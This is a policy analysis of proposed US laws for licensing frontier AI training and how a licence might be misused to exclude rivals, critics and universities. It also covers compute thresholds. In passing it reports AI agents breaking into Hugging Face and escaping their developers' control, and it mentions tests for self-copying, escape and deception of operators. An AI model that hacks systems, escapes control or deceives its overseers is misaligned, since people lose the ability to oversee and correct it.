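# Licensing frontier AI training, and how a licence could be used to shut out rivals, critics and universities

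## What a licence to train AI is, and why it is proposed

A licence to train AI is permission that a developer must get from a public authority before building or releasing one of the most capable AI models. The authority can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it. Governments license airlines, drug makers, banks and power stations on the same principle, but the United States does not yet license AI. As of October 2026, Congress had passed no federal law on AI's risks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The Trump administration relied instead on a voluntary framework that might give officials access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release, Axios reported in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

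A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. To make a language model, a developer collects a vast amount of text and uses many specialised chips to adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. A run for a leading model can take several months. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed case for licensing, put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars. Running a finished model costs far less, so many more people can afford to misuse a dangerous model than to build one. Licensing proposals therefore focus on the few organisations that build the most advanced models.

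Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. Anderljung and colleagues mention 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, which in 2023 was perhaps more than any developer had used for a single model. A developer can calculate the figure before the run starts, so it can know in advance whether it needs permission. But as algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP can produce a more capable model, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate measure of danger.

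A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the most capable in existence. Anderljung and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their definition keeps the rule close to its purpose, but they admit that someone has to judge how dangerous a model is likely to be before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Some of them would rather define the frontier by the novelty of what a developer is attempting.

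### Where permission can apply

An authority could require a licence as early as the purchase of chips, or it could have the chips themselves check for one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would carry out a very large training run only if the developer held a cryptographic licence, a digital approval from the authority that the chip can verify. The authority might license a whole class of work once a developer had passed an audit, or it might approve each run separately.

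*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual route to requiring permission to train AI. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those already required for nuclear plants. Eventually they might have to wait for approval, as people must before launching rockets or carrying out certain high-risk biological experiments.

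A licence to release a finished model is like the rule for medicines, which a company may sell only after proper testing. A law can instead license the organisation, so that nobody may work as a frontier developer without a credential. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, takes roughly this form, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

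The stage at which a licence is required affects how easily someone can misuse it. Before a training run, there is no model to examine. The authority can assess only the plan, the security arrangements and the company, so it largely judges the applicant.

### How a licence differs from other rules

One question separates a licence from the other instruments that lawmakers propose for AI: can the authority say no in advance?

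| Instrument | What the developer must do | Can the authority say no in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apply, then wait for approval | Yes, and silence has the same effect as a no |
| Registration | Report who it is or what it plans | No |
| Mandatory testing | Run set tests and report the results | Only if the law makes official acceptance of the results a condition of going ahead, which turns the test into a licence |
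| Audit | Let outsiders check its practices | No, though the findings may prompt an order |
| Stop order | Nothing, until an order arrives | Yes, but the authority has to make the first move |
| Liability | Pay for harm once it has occurred | No |

The terms a statute uses are a poor guide to whether it requires a licence. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, people "register" with the government, but Anderljung and colleagues note that the programme also involves security assessments to keep bad actors away from the material. A screening that an applicant can fail is a licence in substance. A bill can also use the word "license" without licensing AI companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, a new under secretary of commerce would license the outside organisations that assess AI companies. The companies themselves would face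 audits, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

Stop orders come closest to licences, and much of the 2026 debate concerns them. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A Senate draft would let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Under a draft circulated by the AI company Anthropic, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge first, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. All of these powers let a government act before harm occurs, but unlike a licence, they allow the developer to keep working while officials decide.

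### The case for licensing, and the objections to it

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a prominent early call for licensing before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records him asking Congress to set up an agency that would license all work beyond a given level of capability, enforce safety standards and withdraw licences where necessary. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that models would have to pass before release, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without permission. Altman agreed, but he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with something like the full range of human abilities, and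 not for the models of 2023.

At the hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM was not persuaded by the case for licensing. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, rather than the technology itself. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* described the licensing proposal as not "ready for prime time".

Anderljung and colleagues published their fuller version that July. They too reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warned that licensing the models that existed then could burden developers more than the risk justified. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such a licence would bind and might also protect from competition. The paper notes that contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

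Supporters of licensing argue that it is needed to prevent harms that neither compensation nor punishment can put right. A future model might help a non-expert make a biological weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, or evade human control. Anderljung and colleagues want to regulate development only where the possible damage is that severe. One objection is that no such damage has happened. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the incidents leading AI companies had disclosed by November 2026 had caused neither widespread deaths nor losses above $1 billion. President Trump has gone further and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

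Defenders can reply that a licence exists to prevent the first catastrophe, so the fact that none has happened proves little. That seems right, but on its own it would justify a licence for almost any new technology. It also leaves out the benefits lost when a licence is refused. A model that finds flaws in software can help the people who repair them, and one that helps to design pathogens may help to design vaccines. The premise therefore needs evidence about particular abilities, and about whether they help attackers more than defenders. Anderljung and colleagues list that balance as an open question.

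The case for licensing training, rather than just release, also depends on whether models could cause harm or be stolen before they are released. Theft is plainly possible at that stage. Developers also use new models internally and pay workers to try them out, so a model can have effects well before its release. Restricted access can also fail quickly. When Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up the finished model) to approved researchers in February 2023, users posted them publicly within a week.

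This part of the argument gained force in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. WLRN reports that the incident helped prompt the bills that followed. The Straits Times also attributes the new concern about security to incidents in which agents escaped their developers' control. Such an agent could do harm before its model is released, so a licence covering only release could come too late. It is less clear that a licence to train would have prevented the attack. A direct rule on how developers confine their agents, with penalties for breaking it, might have been as effective.

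The harder objection to licensing a training run is that, as Anderljung and colleagues concede, no rigorous method exists for determining in advance whether a planned model will have broad and dangerous capabilities. They treat this as a reason for caution, since some abilities, such as answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew (researchers dispute how sudden the jumps really are). But the same uncertainty makes it hard to justify refusing a licence, and hard to challenge a refusal. An authority that cannot measure the danger has to rely on a proxy such as compute, or on its own judgement.

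The remaining claim, that penalties after the fact come too late, is a strong argument against relying on liability alone. Anyone can copy a model once its weights are public, and fining the developer does not remove the copies. Criminals and hostile governments will not answer to a US regulator. IBM's plan to regulate uses has the same problem, because it works best on users who obey the law.

The need to act before harm occurs does not by itself justify a licence, because a stop order also takes effect before the harm. The choice between them depends on who should bear the burden when the danger is uncertain. A stop order requires officials to learn of a danger in time and to show that it is serious. Anthropic's draft would have outside evaluators report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, which helps only if the evaluators find the problem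 and the harm arrives slowly. A licence puts the burden on the developer, who may not proceed in a doubtful case. People who expect catastrophic errors to be common will therefore want a licence, while those who expect officials to be slow, mistaken or partial will prefer a stop order.

### Political gatekeeping

The safety argument gives a reason for someone to have the power to stop a dangerous model, but it rests on the assumption that officials will use that power impartially and for that purpose. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the risk of misuse, writing that the power has "real potential for abuse at the hand of narrow political interests". They left open who should hold it and what checks to place on it.

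Political gatekeeping means refusing a licence, delaying it or attaching conditions to it for political advantage rather than for the reasons the law gives. Licensing discretion, the freedom to grant or refuse a licence on the same facts, makes this possible. Discretion is not itself an abuse, and some of it is unavoidable with a technology this uncertain. But an official might refuse a licence out of honest caution or as a favour to a friend, and the two are hard to tell apart because officials rarely write down an improper motive.

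Refusing a licence outright is the plainest way to shut out an applicant and probably the riskiest for the official, because the applicant can show the decision to a court or a newspaper. Delay leaves less evidence and can do nearly as much damage, because a lead in AI does not last. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that developers commonly match or improve on a new result within one to two years, and DeepMind had a stronger model than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. Waiting half a year for a regulator's decision could use up most of such a lead.

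An authority can grant a licence and still get something in return by attaching conditions, some of which may govern a model's answers to users. At the 2023 hearing, Altman suggested that regulation would be useful for setting requirements on how developers choose the values of their systems and how those systems respond to questions that can influence the user. He also suggested that the ability to change a person's beliefs would be a good threshold for requiring a licence. There are sound safety reasons for both ideas, but both would also give the government in power a say over what voters learn from a widely used source of information.

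Selective inspection means searching one company thoroughly and letting another pass with little scrutiny. The Ban Superintelligence Act would give the secretary of a new AI department complete access to a developer's physical and digital infrastructure. Officials could apply a rule that broad to only a few companies, even if its text treats all of them equally. Revocation takes away a licence already granted. Graham thought the threat of going out of business would encourage companies to behave. It might, but it would also give them a reason to please the officials who can carry it out. Something similar can happen without a licensing statute. The Straits Times reported that the US government forced Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The episode does not by itself establish a political motive.

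Both governments and leading firms might want to misuse a licence. A government in power controls the permission, or appoints the people who do. Whichever party governs, it may want to reward allies, punish opponents or keep a capability for itself. A leading firm cannot refuse anyone a licence, so it has to get the licensing authority to keep others out, usually through rules that it can afford and smaller companies cannot. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and supported an agency, warned the senators of this. Trump asked in September 2026 when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. One answer, based on Marcus's warning, is that they may call for regulation that costs them something but costs their rivals much more.

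Altman's record is hard to interpret. In 2023 he told the senators that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading firms, and that start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers should have room to work. Two years later, with another party in power, he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval of models would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew reported in *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). In September 2026 he called the administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios. A leading firm's view of licensing may depend a good deal on who would run the scheme and what the firm stands to lose.

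Rival developers are the most obvious target, since they cannot compete at the frontier without permission. Critics are exposed too, and some of them are developers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and Trump dismissed such calls as "negative forces". If Anthropic needed a licence from an agency that took direction from the president, Amodei would have to consider how every public criticism might affect the company's next application, even if nobody threatened him.

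Drafters are most likely to overlook a licence's effect on universities. Few universities could pay for the legal and security work that a frontier licence demands, and much academic research on large models depends on developers releasing their weights openly, which a licence might forbid. Anderljung and colleagues value that research partly because it helps the public hold AI companies to account. Altman's proposal would exempt researchers who work "at a smaller scale", but that protects a university only while its experiments stay small. Licensing may also extend to research itself. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which defends approval of models before release, says that the danger comes from research as well as development. An authority that accepted this reasoning would have grounds to license laboratories as well as their products.

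## What the bills and frameworks would require

The proposals so far differ a good deal on whether a licence would cover work in the laboratory or only finished products. Some are bills, with legal text that Congress could enact as it stands. Others are frameworks, in which senators describe what a future bill should contain. None had become law by the start of December 2026. Any bill not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

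### The first licensing proposals

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman in May 2023. That September they published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes to manage risk, test models before deployment, govern its data and report incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and people harmed by a model could sue.

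The framework did not specify a compute threshold, a deadline for decisions or any finding that would justify refusing a licence. It also left open whether a company would need the licence before training a model or only before releasing it. Those choices largely determine how much discretion an authority has, and the senators left them to whoever would write the bill.

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower framework. It dealt only with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or built for sensitive fields such as bioengineering. Developers would notify an oversight body before a training run but would need a licence only for release. Licences would come in tiers, so that a low-risk model might get permission for open release while a riskier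 one could go only to vetted customers. This would let the authority restrict a release without blocking it, but would also give it more ways to treat similar applicants differently.

The same month, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that went further. It proposed a new federal agency that would sort AI systems into four levels of concern and require a permit to train or release those in the higher levels. Developers of narrow systems, such as the software in self-driving cars, could get a quick exemption. The agency would review a developer's safeguards against severe security risks and have emergency powers to halt dangerous work. Of the proposals from 2023 and 2024, this one most clearly required permission before training.

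### A veto over release

In December 2024, Romney's group turned its framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and the focus on weapons and cyberattacks, but replaced the tiered licence with a power to prohibit release.

An Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would first design a standard test of how much a model helps someone create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat, compared with what that person could do without it. Anyone who wanted to release a covered model would run the test, notify the office and send it the results. The under secretary in charge could then open a review, and would have to finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice. If the review found that the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks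 to national security, the under secretary could prohibit release.

A developer whose application was refused would be entitled to an explanation. It could ask for a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce, each with its own 90-day limit. A person who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Breaking any other duty in the bill would bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

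This is weaker than a licence, though many people would call it one. The bill forbids the release of a model that the under secretary has prohibited, but it does not expressly forbid release during a review, and the under secretary need not open a review at all. If the office did nothing, a developer that had tested its model and given notice could apparently release it, whereas under a licence it would have to wait. The secretary of commerce could remove most of that difference, because the bill allows regulations that set timelines. A regulation requiring developers to wait until the review ends would make the veto very like a licence, without another vote in Congress.

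The 2024 bill would not require anyone to get permission to start a training run, but developers would have to follow federal standards for reducing the listed risks while they build a model and for protecting its weights from theft. Owners of very large data centres would have to report the centres' locations. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to collect information about foreign customers.

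The bill contains one strong protection against political gatekeeping. The office may not require developers to use its test for anything other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and a prohibition must rest on those same risks, so an official could not lawfully block a model because of how it answers questions about an election. A dishonest official might still exaggerate a cyber risk, but would have to defend the decision in technical terms.

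The protection for smaller developers is much weaker. It is a non-binding statement of Congress's view that new requirements should not keep out new entrants. A university that trained a model above the threshold would have the same duties as the largest company. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

### A licence to develop

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most restrictive AI bill Congress has received. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, with a permission system to follow the pause.

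The ban's scope depends on the definition of superintelligence, and accounts of that definition differ. In their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar describe a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill as introduced and reports a higher threshold, under which the system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that equalled people at many kinds of office work might meet the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

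Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems that display further traits it lists as precursors of superintelligence, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign for the new department to monitor. Existing chatbots can deceive people in some circumstances, so a ban on that capacity could cover products already on sale, while a duty to monitor it would let them stay on sale.

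The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. It would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the 2024 bill. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the number each year. During the pause, nobody could deploy an unreleased covered system, or train, modify or fine-tune any covered system (fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model). The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

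That ending gives the government in power a great deal of control over how long the pause lasts. A president who disliked the AI industry, or who could not get nominees through the Senate, could prolong it without refusing anyone a licence. During the pause, a leading firm could apparently keep selling the models it had already released, while a rival about to launch its first would have nothing to sell. The leading firms' research would suffer most, because they train the most new models, but it is less clear that they would lose the most market share. Many university researchers fine-tune models that companies have released openly, and they would have to stop if the model was above the threshold.

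After the pause, the department would have to approve both the company and each of its models. Stan reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department, in effect a licence for the organisation. Roll Call reports that the company would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* likewise describes authorisation to develop or distribute these models, followed by approval of each model before deployment. The department would therefore control training through the charter.

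The grounds for refusing a licence depend largely on rules the department has yet to write. Sanders and Casar say the rules should ensure safe and secure development and deployment, a much broader mandate than the 2024 bill's list of weapons and cyber risks. They also say a board of AI experts would advise the department. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled.

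Its penalties are the heaviest of any proposal. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Standard reports that others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. Sanders and Casar call this a "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

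To prove recklessness, a prosecutor must show that a person ignored a serious risk that the law forbids the act, but not that the person knew this for certain. The 2024 bill would imprison only someone who knowingly released a model that an official had already prohibited. Because the definition of superintelligence is so uncertain, a recklessness standard could deter a good deal of lawful research and would give prosecutors wide discretion over whom to charge.

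Some people inside the industry support the bill despite this. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements from a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer. The engineer supports the bill because he thinks the present course will most likely end in an "existential catastrophe". Casar argues that other industries may not set rules according to their own tolerance for risk. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Others object to a pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on it.

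### Compulsory testing and access

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that dropped their earlier idea of a licence. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require developers to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, and would bar those who didn't from releasing an advanced system. The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills.

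The department would test for dangers such as weaponisation, loss of human control and attempts by a system to deceive its operators. It would also look for threats to civil liberties and markets, which gives it a wider remit than the 2024 Safety Review Office. After testing, it would give the developer a formal report on the risks. The bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse release because of a bad result, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in every test.

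Even so, the energy secretary would have considerable leverage. A developer must hand over, on request, any material "necessary" for the programme, which may include its code, training data and model weights, and it may not release its model until it complies. A secretary who kept asking for more material could delay a release for a long time without making any finding about safety. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum. That minimum could ruin a start-up or a university laboratory but would hardly affect a leading firm.

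Anyone who takes steps to start a training run counts as a developer under the bill and must take part in the testing programme, although the prohibition covers only release. The bill could lead to a licence later. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing requirements and on monitoring the use of computing hardware. The programme would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. Congress would still have to pass any such scheme, and the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows that the bill has not moved since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

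Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a lighter duty in his *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), introduced on 21 July. It would require providers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government systems, access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. Providers would hand over the weights and the software needed to run the model, and register it in a public list. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a checkpoint without a formal licence. The NSA would share guidance that the provider could ignore.

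This makes Warner's bill much harder to use to keep a company out. If the NSA had not finished its tests after 21 days, the provider could still release the model. A company that refused access would face a penalty of at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed on the market, but the attorney general would first have to give it notice and seven days to comply. The bill does not fully settle which models count as frontier models. It defines them by their ability to perform tasks that pose serious risks, and a new board would write and revise the tests for that ability. The bill also has no procedure for a company to dispute its test results. That matters less than it would under a licence if the developer intends to release the model anyway, though it could still lose government customers because of a damaging classified report.

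These bills all regulate what developers do with models. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), introduced in March 2026, would instead halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Developers would not need permission to train models, but the bill would limit the supply of computing power. That would burden companies that already own large data centres less than those that still need to build them.

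### Powers to stop a developer

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders against an "imminent catastrophic risk". These orders could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. An order could therefore apply to a training run, or to a model that has never left the company.

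The *FRONTIER Act* defines catastrophic risk fairly narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Risks from information that people can already get elsewhere do not count. These limits would make it hard to suspend a company merely because its chatbot criticised the president.

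The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the risk must be near but the disaster need not be. A model that could help someone make a weapon poses that risk from the day it exists, even if nobody is likely to use it that way for years. A secretary could therefore argue that almost any model with dangerous abilities met the test. To limit the power to true emergencies, the bill would need to require that the harm itself be close.

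The bill would also have the Commerce Department license organisations to assess the largest AI developers. Every large developer would publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also face assessments by the licensed organisations. An assessor would have to be independent of the AI industry and judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved turned out to fall short of that standard, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

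This rule gives assessors a strong reason to be careful. It also means an official could trouble a particular developer by putting pressure on its assessor. Panels of experts would advise on granting and revoking these licences, and the department would have to make its rules through public notice and comment, which should make crude favouritism easier to see. The burden would at least fall on few companies. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have sent licensed auditors every six months to any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

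Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

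Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, but it might not have applied to that breach. It covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, while the agent that broke into Hugging Face used an unreleased model and began inside a test. The bill also covers only systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so it could exclude a newly launched model in its first months, when the model's faults are least well known. The FRONTIER Act does better here because its orders extend to development and internal use.

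In the Senate, the most important negotiations were between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The majority leader, John Thune, was also involved. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. One idea in the talks was to let a court decide whether to block a release.

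Under that combination, the developer would have to show that it had taken care, but the government would have to convince a judge before it could stop anything. A judge appointed for life has less reason than a commerce secretary to please the president. But courts are slow and few judges know much about AI, so the scheme would probably need a short deadline and a way for the court to get independent technical advice.

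The talks stalled within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that disagreements over how far to go had returned. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. A separate Democratic bill to create an AI Safety Board failed to advance the same day.

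### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it controls | Who decides | Finding needed to refuse or stop | Main penalty | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Licence for developers of advanced or high-risk models | Independent oversight body | Not defined | Enforcement by the body, and lawsuits | Unclear |
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework (2024) | Tiered licence for release | Oversight body, form left open | Weak safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber threats | Not specified | Notice only |
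| Center for AI Policy model bill (2024) | Permit to train or release higher-risk systems | New federal agency | Weak safeguards against severe security risks | Civil and criminal penalties | Yes |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Veto over release | Under secretary of commerce | Insufficiently reduced weapons or cyber risks | 10 years in prison; $1 million a day | Safety standards only |
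| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Release without taking part in testing | Energy secretary | Failure to take part or hand over material | At least $1 million a day | Duty to take part, but no permission |
| Secure AI Act (2026) | NSA access 21 days before release | Nobody can refuse | None | At least $100,000 a day | No |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Emergency orders; licences for assessors | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation per day in the earlier draft | Yes, by order |
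| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Slowdown and shutdown orders | Homeland Security | A serious incident | $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | No, only systems offered to others |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Charter for the company; approval of each release | New Department of AI | Breach of rules the department will write | 20 years in prison; 10-year industry ban | Yes |
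| Cruz–Klobuchar talks (2026) | Duty of care; blocking of unsafe models | Commerce secretary, possibly a court | Not settled | Not settled | Mainly release |

The two proposals that clearly require permission before training, one from the Center for AI Policy and one from Sanders and Casar, also give the authority some of the widest grounds for refusing it. This is partly because there is no model to test before training. The FRONTIER Act applies to training with a narrower legal test, but it uses "imminent" loosely, which weakens that advantage.

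### After the November 2026 elections

The elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, by 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

These majorities are not large enough to pass a licensing law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all agreed. President Trump could still veto the bill, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing for new models. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so it would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

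Sanders nonetheless intends to revive his bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Some Democrats want Congress to take it up first. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, has called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence on the first day. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to add a ban on AI systems that design more capable ones. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a bill that would prohibit models that can improve themselves this way until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

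Sanders may not control what happens to his bill, however, because the last version went to the Commerce Committee and he expects to chair the committee on health, education and labour. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. The framework would require developers to promptly report serious incidents, such as losing control of an AI agent or the failure of a critical safeguard, according to Crowell & Moring.

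Other influential Democrats have proposed measures short of a licence. Senator John Hickenlooper wants strong requirements for outside evaluation, and he has proposed a select committee on AI to bring the work together. Cruz objects to taking the subject away from existing committees, but he told reporters that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has promised comprehensive legislation but has not committed to a select committee.

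Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January and wants his shutdown bill passed before then. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but its future depends partly on how it treats state law. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, and it is uncertain whether Obernolte will accept it. If he does, a law that combines audits with emergency orders looks more likely in the next Congress than one requiring a licence to train.

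## Who must apply: compute, revenue and capability thresholds

A licensing law has to define who needs a licence, and the definition can shut people out before any official reads an application. Most of the bills in Congress set a compute threshold, while some use a company's revenue and others use a model's capabilities. A drafter also has to decide who may change the definition later, because whoever has that power can bring a developer into the scheme or let one out.

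### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the size of a training run in advance from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words it will learn from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. That gives a simple formula:

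Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold of 10^25 in Sanders and Casar's bill but below the 10^26 in Hawley and Blumenthal's.

Another method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run, and utilisation, which is the share of that top speed the chips achieve in practice. An authority can use this method to check a developer's figure, because a cloud provider's records show how many chips the developer rented and for how long.

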